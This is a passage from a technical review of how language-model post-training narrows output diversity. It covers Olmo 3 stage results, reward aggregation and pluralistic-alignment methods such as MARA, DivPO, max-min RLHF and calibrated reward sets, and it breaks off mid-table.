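| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA with forward KL did best on quality and on the number of distinct answers, but mean pairwise embedding distance did not recover. Each count of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so the reverse-KL version's lead over RLOO could be due to chance. Ordinary training had also barely reduced the number of distinct answers, so MARA had little loss to reverse on that measure.

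The chemistry experiments used a language model that writes molecules as text. The reward combined how tightly a molecule binds to a protein in simulation, how drug-like it is, and whether chemists could make it. With 10,000 reward calculations per run, the standard method, REINVENT, found 6,569 different molecules with a reward above 0.80 and 1,614 above 0.85. MARA found 6,834 and 1,796. On a second task that restricted the chemical reactions, REINVENT found 5,433 above 0.80 and 1,098 above 0.85, while MARA found 5,635 and 1,235.

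The gains range from 4% to 12%. Only two of the four exceed both methods' standard deviations between runs: those for molecules scoring above 0.80 on the first task and above 0.85 on the second. Some gains also disappeared when the researchers changed the reward's weight. At one such setting, REINVENT found 1,488 molecules scoring above 0.85 on the restricted task, compared with 1,404 for MARA. The number of structurally distinct groups among the molecules did not improve consistently either.

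### Where the threshold falls

MARA ignores differences in quality above the threshold, so the threshold has to separate good answers from bad ones. This is simple in mathematics, where a checker can mark each answer right or wrong. For open-ended tasks, GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch, so whether an answer passes depends on its rank in that batch rather than on whether it is acceptable.

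A good answer that falls just below the threshold becomes less likely than it would be without MARA. If the threshold in the weekend example were 0.85 instead of 0.75, mountain answers would still get a bonus but city answers would not. City answers would then have a 1.1% share, compared with 1.9% after ordinary training. The same could happen to an unpopular but reasonable view if the reward model scores it slightly lower because it learned from people who disagree with it. A lower threshold would include that view, but any bad answers that also scored above the threshold would become as likely as the best ones.

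Even a perfect threshold would only make individual good answers equally likely, so views that can be expressed in more good answers would still appear more often. If the model can write a million good answers for one view and 100,000 for another, the second view would get about 9% of the good answers. MARA also acts only on answers the model generates during training, so it can't bring back a view that has stopped appearing.

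## Where the Olmo 3 language models lose diversity

After learning to predict text, general-purpose language models go through several kinds of training, only some of which use a reward. To find out which kind reduces diversity, researchers need a copy of the model from every stage, and most companies don't publish these. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, released the copies and the training data. Karouzos and colleagues used the copies to compare 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, drawing 16 answers to each prompt.

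### Three stages and three training lines

Post-training of Olmo 3 has up to three stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on prompts with example answers, which makes those answers more probable. It uses no reward. The examples can come from people or from other language models, called teachers.

The second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. If p is the model at the start of this stage, q the model in training, y₊ the better answer and y₋ the worse one, DPO minimises

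loss = −log σ( (1/λ) · [ log( q(y₊) / p(y₊) ) − log( q(y₋) / p(y₋) ) ] )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. No separate reward model is necessary, but Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, point out that DPO has the same optimum as reward training with a KL penalty, the reward-tilted distribution. DPO is therefore a form of steering towards a reward, even though no program ever computes the reward.

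The third stage is reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. A program tests whether an answer is correct, for instance by running the code the model wrote. Olmo 3 uses a version of GRPO without a KL penalty.

The developers combined these stages in three ways. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. The developers first trained them on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then applied DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct models answer directly. To make them, the developers started from the Think model after its first stage and trained it on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three GPT models. DPO and reinforcement learning followed. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

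### Losses at each stage

The main measure of diversity was the average embedding distance between pairs of the 16 answers, with any written-out reasoning removed. The changes below are in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Training line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
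| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, so sixteen answers counted as fewer than two different ones. (Both measures use the same embeddings, so the second is not independent confirmation.)

The Instruct row does not show that diversity rose during one stage of training. Because Instruct started from the Think model, its diversity fell from 100% to 38%, rose to 62% when it learned from the broader examples, and then fell to 39% and 34%. Imitation can therefore restore diversity as well as reduce it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from other experiments, in which supervised fine-tuning moved diversity towards that of the training examples, whether it started above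 or below that level.

Karouzos and colleagues think that the number of teachers explains much of the difference between Think and Instruct. This is plausible, but the two sets of examples also differ in subject matter and format. The researchers tested one of these differences by giving the Think models an empty reasoning section, so that they had to answer immediately. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and that it hardly changed on PRISM, a collection of questions about values and controversial topics. But their results show clear increases on summaries: the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 for Reddit posts, and rose from 0.091 to 0.220 for one set of news articles. The summaries also got much worse, so some of this variety may come from bad summaries.

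The sampling settings don't explain the losses. All models ran at a temperature of 0.6, which favors probable words more than the base model's recommended temperature of 1.0 does. The lower setting reduced the base model's diversity by 11%, so a comparison with the base model at its recommended setting would show an even larger loss.

### Varied wording and similar meaning

On PRISM, the distance fell by 78% in Think, from 0.408 to 0.091, and nearly all of the drop happened during supervised fine-tuning. Instruct ended at almost the same level, 0.090. The RL-Zero models kept about 95% of the base model's diversity on these questions.

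The wording became more varied over the same training. The length-corrected score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.24 to 0.74 on PRISM in Think. On prompts for short stories it rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained models therefore seem to express similar content in more varied wording. But the score pools the words of all 16 answers, so part of the rise may be due to the base model repeating itself within single answers.

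Contradictions between answers give a less clear result. On PRISM, where a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh agreement, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers may therefore still take different positions on some questions, but the score isn't enough to confirm this. The method is also rough for long answers, because it compares each sentence in one answer with the sentence in the same position in another.

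The loss of variety came with a large gain in quality. A language model acting as judge preferred the stories by Think and Instruct to those by the base model more than 97% of the time. It preferred stories by the RL-Zero models, which had kept their variety, in only about half of their comparisons.

### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

Some of the lost diversity was only a variety of mistakes. To separate the removal of errors from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers and once over the correct ones only. The share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

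(base, correct − trained, correct) / (base, all − trained, all)

For the final Think model, their published distances give these shares:

| Task | All answers, base → Think | Correct answers, base → Think | Share of loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.349 → 0.196 | 0.333 → 0.187 | 95% |
| MATH (geometry) | 0.198 → 0.122 | 0.145 → 0.091 | 71% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 → 0.051 | 0.135 → 0.050 | 70% |
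| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.089 | 0.196 → 0.064 | 65% |

The paper's text gives lower shares, 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. For the Instruct model, 38% of the MBPP loss comes from removed errors, so the two parts may be mixed up in the text. On either set of figures, most of the IFEval loss is real narrowing. On HumanEval, another programming test, only about 10% of the loss is real narrowing, because most of the base model's answers were wrong, in many different ways.

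These shares are approximate. Diversity among correct answers can be measured only on prompts with at least two correct answers, so the base model's figure leaves out the prompts it did worst on. Think's figure includes more of those prompts.

A common way to improve accuracy is to draw many answers and return the most frequent one. This voting helps little if the model's correct answers have narrowed to the same solution. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had less room to improve, but the pattern also holds at equal accuracy. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both got about 49% right. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model.

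Questions about values have no answer key, so the same split is impossible for PRISM. (Whether moral questions call for varied answers at all is a separate case.)

### How much of the loss comes from rewards

The Olmo 3 results are evidence that the reward is not the only cause of lost diversity. Think lost most of its diversity by imitating two teacher models, before it was trained on any preference pairs or rewards. The reinforcement learning stage rewarded correct answers to checkable tasks, so it provides little evidence about reward models trained on human choices, such as the one that led to nearly identical summaries in Kirk and colleagues' experiments.

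But rewards may still be partly responsible for the loss. DeepSeek-R1 got its reasoning ability from reinforcement learning, so a reward may already have narrowed its worked solutions, and Olmo 3 could have inherited that narrowness. In the Instruct line, DPO removed more than a third of the diversity left after supervised fine-tuning.

The 93% of their diversity that the RL-Zero models kept is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these models had barely changed. On GSM8K they got between 50% and 61% right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. One version improved a lot on HumanEval, from below 20% to about 66%. Its programs were slightly more diverse overall than the base model's, but the distance between correct programs fell from 0.123 to 0.071.

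More direct evidence comes from d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. They built problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points match. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it uses, so the test needs no embeddings. If q is the share of each solution among a model's correct answers, their measure of diversity is

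1 − Σ q²

which is the probability that two correct answers use different solutions. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on five kinds of problem with three reinforcement learning methods, and diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. In the most extreme one, the model had found more than one solution to 73 of 128 programming problems before training, and to only 22 in one of the runs afterwards.

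Checkable rewards can therefore considerably reduce the variety of a model's correct answers, even though they give every correct answer the same score. This is probably because, as Sinha and colleagues describe, training reinforces common answers more often than rare ones. To counter this, d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each correct solution the model finds and keep training on all of them equally. This increased both accuracy and diversity, but the model still has to find a solution once before it can be stored.

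### Similar answers from different companies' models

If many developers train on the same teachers' output, their models should also become more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from chatbot users, such as writing a motto or a product description. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, used some of the same phrases to describe iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause, but mention shared data and training on other models' output as possibilities.

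Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the answers from 25 models formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute much of this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They obtained the answers of 43 of the original models and labelled what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 90.2% of answers. Weaving, at 3.3%, was not even the second most common image, and the rest was a long list of rare comparisons. These labels describe the answers better, but they hardly show them to be more diverse.

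Their objection to the similarity scores matters more. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they can score high even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request with clearly different ideas have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The original baseline was unrelated answers to different requests, which have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. In one of the original experiments, 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8. That is about two or three times the share among pairs with clearly different ideas, so the models' answers are more alike than the shared request alone explains, but by far less than the original baseline suggested.

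Neither team has a human baseline. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and a thousand people might choose it nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Reward models' scores correlated less with the average rating when people rated the answers about equally or disagreed about them. Some of this is unavoidable, since correlations shrink when the ratings cover a narrow range. But when a reward model gives clearly different scores to equally good answers, a strong tilt magnifies those differences.

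### Raters' taste for familiar text

Such gaps may also have a consistent direction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, and call this typicality bias. They model it as

reward = true quality + α · log p(y)

where p(y) is the base model's probability of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the reward-tilted distribution gives

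g(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + λα) · exp(λ · true quality)

The bias thus raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than one. If all answers are equally good, the last factor cancels, but common answers still become more likely and rare ones less likely.

In the weekend example, if the answers have equal true quality, an unbiased reward would leave the shares at 60% for beaches, 30% for mountains and 10% for cities. With α = 0.57 and λ = 5, the exponent is 3.85, and the shares become 93.4%, 6.5% and 0.1%.

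The value of 0.57 comes from a test on HelpSteer, a collection of rated answers. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and checked whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model was rated more helpful. The more probable answer tended to get the higher rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. They calculated probability per token, so the estimate doesn't apply exactly to whole answers like those in the weekend example. Predictable text may also be clearer, so part of the measured effect may be a reasonable preference for clarity.

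Typicality bias can explain the diversity lost in preference training, but not the larger loss that came before it in Olmo 3. The larger loss also came first in Zhang and colleagues' own test on Tulu 3, another open family of models. With an ordinary request for a poem, diversity (mean pairwise embedding distance, as a percentage) fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the total loss came before the model saw any preference pairs.

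### Asking for several answers at once

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at generation time alone can't repair the loss of diversity, though the only such change they tested was removing the reasoning section. Zhang and colleagues tried another, which they call Verbalized Sampling. They prompt the model for five answers, each with its probability, and optionally tell it to choose only answers with a probability below 10%. They reason that the most typical reply to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied set.

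On the Tulu 3 model after DPO, Verbalized Sampling raised diversity from 10.8% to about 30%, two thirds of the base model's level. In writing tasks on other models, it increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The measurements covered 30 answers from six separate requests, so they also include repetition across requests. Quality stayed about the same in the larger models but dropped somewhat in the smaller ones.

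Asking for a list of answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. Human raters scored the variety of jokes, from 1 to 4, at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain request for five jokes and 3.01 for Verbalized Sampling, which also asks for probabilities. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used questions with many right answers and found no consistent advantage in asking for probabilities over simply asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87.2% when the request also asked for probabilities.

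Other changes at generation time restore less diversity. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the fixed markers around each turn of a chat make answers more alike, and that a high temperature does not undo this. Repeating a request many times doesn't help much either. d'Aliberti and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to solve each problem 512 times, and on programming problems with several hundred possible solutions, it found between one and four. The combined answers of two different models included more solutions than either model found alone.

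Changing the prompt can also produce variety that is partly superficial. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet known for startling images, the embeddings spread out much more and the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

A different request can recover some of the many answers that a trained model still contains but almost never gives to an ordinary request. The conclusion that generation-time changes can't help is therefore too strong, at least for creative writing. But even Verbalized Sampling left Tulu 3 a third less diverse than its base model, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it on contested questions like those in PRISM, where the missing answers may be people's views.

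### Preference pairs that favour rare answers

Preference training can also preserve more variety if developers choose the pairs differently. Ordinary DPO often contrasts the highest-reward answer with the lowest-reward one. Lanchantin and colleagues' method, DivPO, draws a pool of answers, uses reward to select a good group and a bad group, and contrasts the rarest good answer with the most common bad one. This trains the model away from common answers as well as poor ones. Rarity can be measured by low probability under the model, by unusual words, or by using another language model as a judge.

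In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person's first name, birthplace and job. Before DivPO training, it chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. DivPO produced up to 45.6% more diverse attributes than ordinary DPO. The paper also reports a 74.6% increase in story diversity at similar quality, though in the experiment with story titles the model wrote only five keywords for each title.

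In the first test, every answer in the right format counted as equally good, so the reward did not put rare answers at a disadvantage. With a learned reward model, DivPO has the same weakness as MARA. A rare but reasonable view that scores just below the threshold never becomes the preferred answer in a pair.

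## One reward for people who disagree

When raters judge answers to a question about values, an answer may get a slightly lower reward only because slightly fewer raters agreed with it. How often that answer still appears after steering depends on how the reward model combines the raters' choices and on the strength λ. Whether the outcome is acceptable depends on what a model should offer people who disagree.

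### Three kinds of pluralism

Suppose someone asks a language model whether to turn down a job abroad in order to stay near their ageing parents. In the population, 55% of people would say "stay" and 45% would say "go". Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can serve such a population:

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers, for example in one reply that makes the case for staying and the case for going. (The Overton window is the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable.)
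- A steerable model answers faithfully from the perspective that a user or developer specifies. It argues for staying if the user puts family duty first, and for going if the user puts personal freedom first.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, so it says "stay" in about 55 of 100 runs.

A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. A model that always sets out both sides, for instance, never simply says "stay" or "go", so its answers don't match the population's. The Olmo 3 models' narrower answers on PRISM may therefore matter for one kind of pluralism but not another.

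Distributional pluralism does little for someone who asks only once. If each user wants the answer that fits their own values, a model that always says "stay" satisfies 55% of them. A model that says "stay" 55% of the time satisfies 50.5% (0.55² + 0.45²). A steerable model could satisfy everyone who mentions what they value. Sorensen and colleagues recommend matching a population's answers for work that models its views, such as simulating a society or testing survey questions before real people answer them.

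### How a single reward averages divided raters

Most reward models assume that the gap between two rewards determines how many raters prefer one answer to the other:

share of raters who prefer A to B = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. If 55% of raters prefer "stay", the fitted gap is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. For a 75/25 split it is log 3, or about 1.10. The table shows the shares in the reward-tilted distribution if the base model gives both answers equally often.

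| Strength λ | Majority answer, 55/45 split | Minority answer, 55/45 split | Minority answer, 75/25 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 25% |
| 5 | 73% | 27% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | 0.002% |
| 20 | 98% | 1.8% | practically 0 |
| 50 | over 99.99% | 0.004% | practically 0 |

At λ = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split because the exponential in the tilt cancels the logarithm in the gap. Combining the votes into one reward therefore doesn't remove the minority's answer in this example, but strong steering does, even when the raters are almost evenly divided.

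Averaging causes a separate problem when groups of raters want opposite things. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show that the best-fitting single reward reproduces the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much of the feedback each group supplies. Suppose a group that supplies 70% of the feedback prefers answer A nine times out of ten, while the other group prefers it twice out of ten. The average is 69%, which gives A a reward advantage of 0.80. The first group's choices imply an advantage of 2.20, and the second group's imply a disadvantage of 1.39. Steering towards the single reward therefore moves the model away from what the second group prefers at any λ.

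They also prove a lower bound on what a group loses compared with a model trained on its own reward. Other things being equal, the bound is proportional to

λ² · (how distinctive the group's preferences are) · (1 − the group's share of the feedback)

so small and unusual groups have the most to lose. (The growth with λ can't continue for ever if the rewards have a limited range, because that also limits the loss.)

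A single reward can fail the smaller group even when the two groups' preferences are compatible. In an experiment with film reviews, the larger group wanted positive text of any length, while the smaller group wanted short text of any tone. A short, positive text would have pleased both, but the trained model wrote very positive text without keeping it short.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

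With three or more answers, the ranking also depends on which kind of support is counted. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats this as a voting problem. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, which comes from an 18th-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it to another candidate answer, averaged over all the other candidates.

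Suppose the question about the job has a third answer, to go for one year. Of the people asked, 55% rank the answers "stay", "one year", "go", and the other 45% rank them "one year", "go", "stay". "Stay" beats each of the others with 55% of the vote, for a score of 0.55. "One year" gets 45% against "stay" and 100% against "go", for a score of 0.725. The reward model gives "one year" the highest reward, although a majority ranks "stay" first.

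This rule favours answers that few people strongly object to. That may be a sensible way to compromise, but it can also favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some raters love and others hate.

The ranking also depends on which candidates are compared. Without "go", which every rater considers worse than "one year", "stay" would win by 55 to 45. This matters in practice because language models write many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies can change the rewards of other answers, so the learned reward partly reflects how often the model expressed each idea.

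Many developers replace a divided vote with the majority's choice before they train the reward model. This changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. In the example, "stay" wins both its contests and now gets the highest reward. A 55/45 vote also produces the same label as a unanimous one, so the reward model can no longer learn from the labels that the gap in reward should be small.

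Keeping raters' disagreement in the training data may help even when the goal is safety. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's responses to prompts involving gender. Raters gave different scores to the same response in about 85% of cases. Training on all the individual ratings produced a reduction in toxicity about 53% larger than training on majority votes. Part of this gain may come from having more data, since each response had about three ratings.

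### Training towards one side of a value

Default answers show only how a model responds when the prompt doesn't mention a perspective. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) also tests whether a model trained to favour one view can still express the opposite view when a user asks for it.

They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday questions that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each question has two possible answers, which represent opposite sides of one of six cultural values:

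- acceptance of hierarchy or equal standing
- personal autonomy or loyalty to a group
- predictability or comfort with uncertainty
- competition and status or care and quality of life
- long-term benefits or present commitments
- enjoyment or restraint

One question, for example, is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, for a total of twelve runs per setting. They kept back 1,536 questions for testing, including all those about work and family, to see whether the effects spread to new topics.

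They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning on a learned reward to Llama-3.1. Before and after training, they measured how often the model chose the trained side when the prompt named no perspective. Default collapse means this share approaches 100%. They also measured steerability, the share of questions on which the model followed each side when firmly instructed to, and recognition, the share on which it could identify which answer matched a description of each side.

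These are the averages for Llama-3.1 with supervised fine-tuning:

| Stage | Default answer on the trained side | Steerable to both sides | Both sides recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After training on one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

(The first figure is 50% by construction, because each value has one run in each direction.)

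Steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 training steps. It fell by almost the same amount on questions about work and family, which training had not covered. The model had therefore learned a general preference for one side of the value, not just answers to particular questions.

As with Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning caused a large loss of diversity without any reward. DPO caused nearly complete default collapse at every strength from λ = 0.5 to 20, but more than 80% of the questions remained steerable at λ = 0.5, compared with fewer than 25% at λ = 20. A model can therefore choose one side almost every time and still follow the other when asked, provided the training was mild.

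The loss is smaller in ordinary conversation than the multiple-choice results suggest. When the models answered in their own words, another language model rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 7 is the requested side and 4 is neutral. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3.1's answers to requests for the untrained side averaged 5.12, down from 6.28 before training. The model almost never chose that side from a list, but it still argued for it when asked, though less clearly than before.

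### Higher strength and flipped labels

In the reinforcement learning runs, the program calculated the average reward and the KL penalty exactly over the two answers instead of estimating them from samples. Failure to sample the less common answer therefore can't cause default collapse in these runs, though it can with GRPO.

The default moved further towards the trained side as λ rose. The model chose that side on 52% of questions at λ = 5, 57% at λ = 10 and 69% at λ = 20. From λ = 50 to λ = 1,000, the figure ranged from 86% to 96%. On multiple-choice questions, steerability and recognition also fell faster at higher strengths.

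In free-text answers, the default again rose with λ, from 4.42 at λ = 5 to 6.16 at λ = 1,000 on the seven-point scale. But steerability fell with longer training at every λ, and it ended lowest when λ was low, at 4.31 for λ = 10 compared with 5.38 for λ = 1,000. The evidence that a higher λ makes a model harder to steer therefore comes only from multiple choice.

The results under weak steering are also less reliable. At λ = 10, the model put only 13% of its probability on the two answer letters, and 31% of its free-text answers were malformed or didn't address the question. A likely reason is that the training objective compared the two answers only with each other, so nothing kept their combined probability high.

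Dierking and colleagues then simulated disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. The table gives the share of default answers on the side that most labels favoured.

| Strength λ | No labels flipped | 25% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 58% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 93% | 70% |

When a quarter of people disagreed with the majority, their labels made almost no difference under strong steering. The reward models trained on the combined labels still gave the majority's side a higher reward on nearly every question, including new ones.

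With 45% of labels flipped, the reward models' typical gap was at most 0.01, far below the 0.20 that a 55/45 split implies in the Bradley–Terry model. The models had trained for only six or seven steps, and each question had a single label, so the training data contained no conflicting labels for the same question. The strengths in this table therefore can't be compared with those in the earlier calculation.

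The direction of the small gaps still mattered. The reward models gave the majority's side the higher reward on about 66% of the test questions (calculated from the published results), although only 55% of the labels favoured it. The language model's default then reached 70%, so much of the increase from 55% came from the reward models, before any steering.

### Failing to recognise the other view

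A model may fail to express a view because it refuses, or because it can't tell what the view implies for the question. To tell these apart, Dierking and colleagues asked the model which answer matched a stated principle, without asking it to adopt the principle. The model also failed this test on most of the questions where steering failed.

They then trained the collapsed Llama-3.1 models on recognition questions alone. Steerability rose from about 1% to 95% after a few updates, while the models still defaulted to the trained side on 90% of questions. In free text, the score for following either side rose to 6.63, above the original model's 6.28. The quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had suppressed the ability rather than erased it.

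The repair was less complete in some of the twelve runs. The default fell to 35% in one, and only 21% of free-text answers were valid in another. The recognition questions are also worded like the steering questions, and their correct answers include both sides, so training on them may have taught the model to follow stated principles in general.

Other figures also weaken the evidence linking recognition to steerability. Before any training, 88% of questions were steerable and 76% were recognised, so on at least 12% the model followed both sides without passing the recognition test. In a smaller experiment with US survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans, one-sided training lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still raised steerability there, to 66%.

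The original training deliberately targeted one value at a time, so these figures don't measure how much steerability a commercial model has lost. Real post-training combines many goals and may include examples that teach the model to adopt different perspectives. The experiment also ran each combination of settings only once, so it gives no estimate of chance variation.

Other evidence suggests that ordinary training also causes some loss of diversity. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* finds that current instruction tuning makes models harder to steer towards subjective judgements and worse at matching a distribution of answers. Models trained only to predict text do better on both but follow instructions poorly. The paper proposes Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on more than 40 datasets where it must infer from the prompt what range of answers to produce.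 This improved both instruction following and pluralism.

### Max-min training

If averaging overrides a small group, a developer can fit a separate reward model for each group. Chakraborty and colleagues fit these models to the pooled choices while estimating which group each choice came from. They then train the language model to maximise the lowest reward that any group receives, with the usual KL penalty.

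In this example, 80% of people want to stay, 20% want to go, and both groups find going for one year acceptable:

| Answer | Reward for the 80% group | Reward for the 20% group | Weighted average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Go | 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| One year | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Without a penalty, a model trained on the average always outputs "stay", and a max-min model always outputs "one year". The smaller group is better off with the max-min model, but the answers are no more varied. If the compromise were worth only 0.4 to each group, the max-min model would instead output "stay" and "go" equally often, which gives both groups 0.5. It would do the same even if the groups made up 99% and 1% of the population.

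Chakraborty and colleagues report that max-min training outperformed existing methods on GPT-2 and the larger Tulu2-7B. It requires training and running a reward model for each group. A harder problem is that identifying the worst-off group relies on rewards being comparable between groups. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards doesn't change the choices that its reward model predicts, but it can change which group has the lowest reward and therefore which answer the method selects.

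People within a group may also disagree too much for one reward to represent them. In Ali and colleagues' data, agreement about toxicity within each gender, ethnic or political group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A separate reward for women or for conservatives would still average over people who disagree.

### A set of rewards that matches the raters

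*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains a small set of reward models and gives each a weight. It doesn't require groups or the identities of raters. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that score one answer higher equals the share of raters who prefer that answer.

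For the 55/45 question, two reward models would be enough, one that scores "stay" higher, with a weight of 0.55, and one that scores "go" higher, with a weight of 0.45. A developer could train a separate language model on each and choose between the two at random, using the weights as probabilities. "Go" would still appear in 45% of answers, however strong the training, but each language model could still collapse onto a single way of arguing for its answer.

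The same set of language models can support other kinds of pluralism. A program can show all the models' answers together, or let users choose the model that fits their values.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally intractable in general, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can be approximately calibrated. The number of reward models needs to grow only in proportion to 1/ε to bring the average squared error below ε. In practice, they train the reward models one at a time, each on the disagreement the earlier ones don't explain, and readjust the weights after each addition.

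Researchers tested sets of up to eight reward models on four preference datasets, three rated by people and one scored by other models. Sets of two to four models beat the best possible result for a single reward that always sides with the majority. The improvement levelled off at about six models.

This comparison counts each reward model as a yes-or-no vote, so a single reward has a squared error of at least 0.45², or about 0.20, on a question that splits people 55/45. But a single Bradley–Terry reward could match that split exactly if it were read as a probability. The set's advantage is that it preserves the split under strong steering, which a single reward can't ensure.

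Halpern and colleagues checked that the reward models in a set encoded different preferences by using each one to rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed, though less on Reddit summaries than on the other collections. The researchers compared rankings instead of training separate language models, so the results don't show how varied the final models would be.

Each reward added to the set needs its own training, and a full system also needs a language model for each reward. The rewards may also fail to represent any real person's outlook. Suppose raters split evenly on a question about religion and on another about taxes. Two rewards can match both splits however the religious views are paired with the views on taxes, so a calibrated set might combine opinions that few people hold together.

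### Stance-distribution matching

A developer can also specify directly how often each view should appear. The method that Dierking and colleagues propose for this, stance-distribution matching, adds a second penalty to the usual objective:

average reward − (1/λ) · KL(model ‖ base model) − w · KL(shares of views ‖ target shares)

Here w is the weight of the new penalty. At the optimum, the share of each view is proportional to

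(its share under ordinary steering)^(1 − α) · (its target share)^α, with α = λw / (1 + λw)

A larger w moves the shares closer to their targets. As the steering strength λ grows without limit, each view's share becomes proportional to its target share times exp(best reward for that view / w), so strong steering alone does not eliminate any view with a positive target share.

For the question with a 55/45 split and an even base model, a target of 55/45 and w = 1 give these shares:

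| Strength λ | Minority answer, ordinary steering | Minority answer, with the second penalty |
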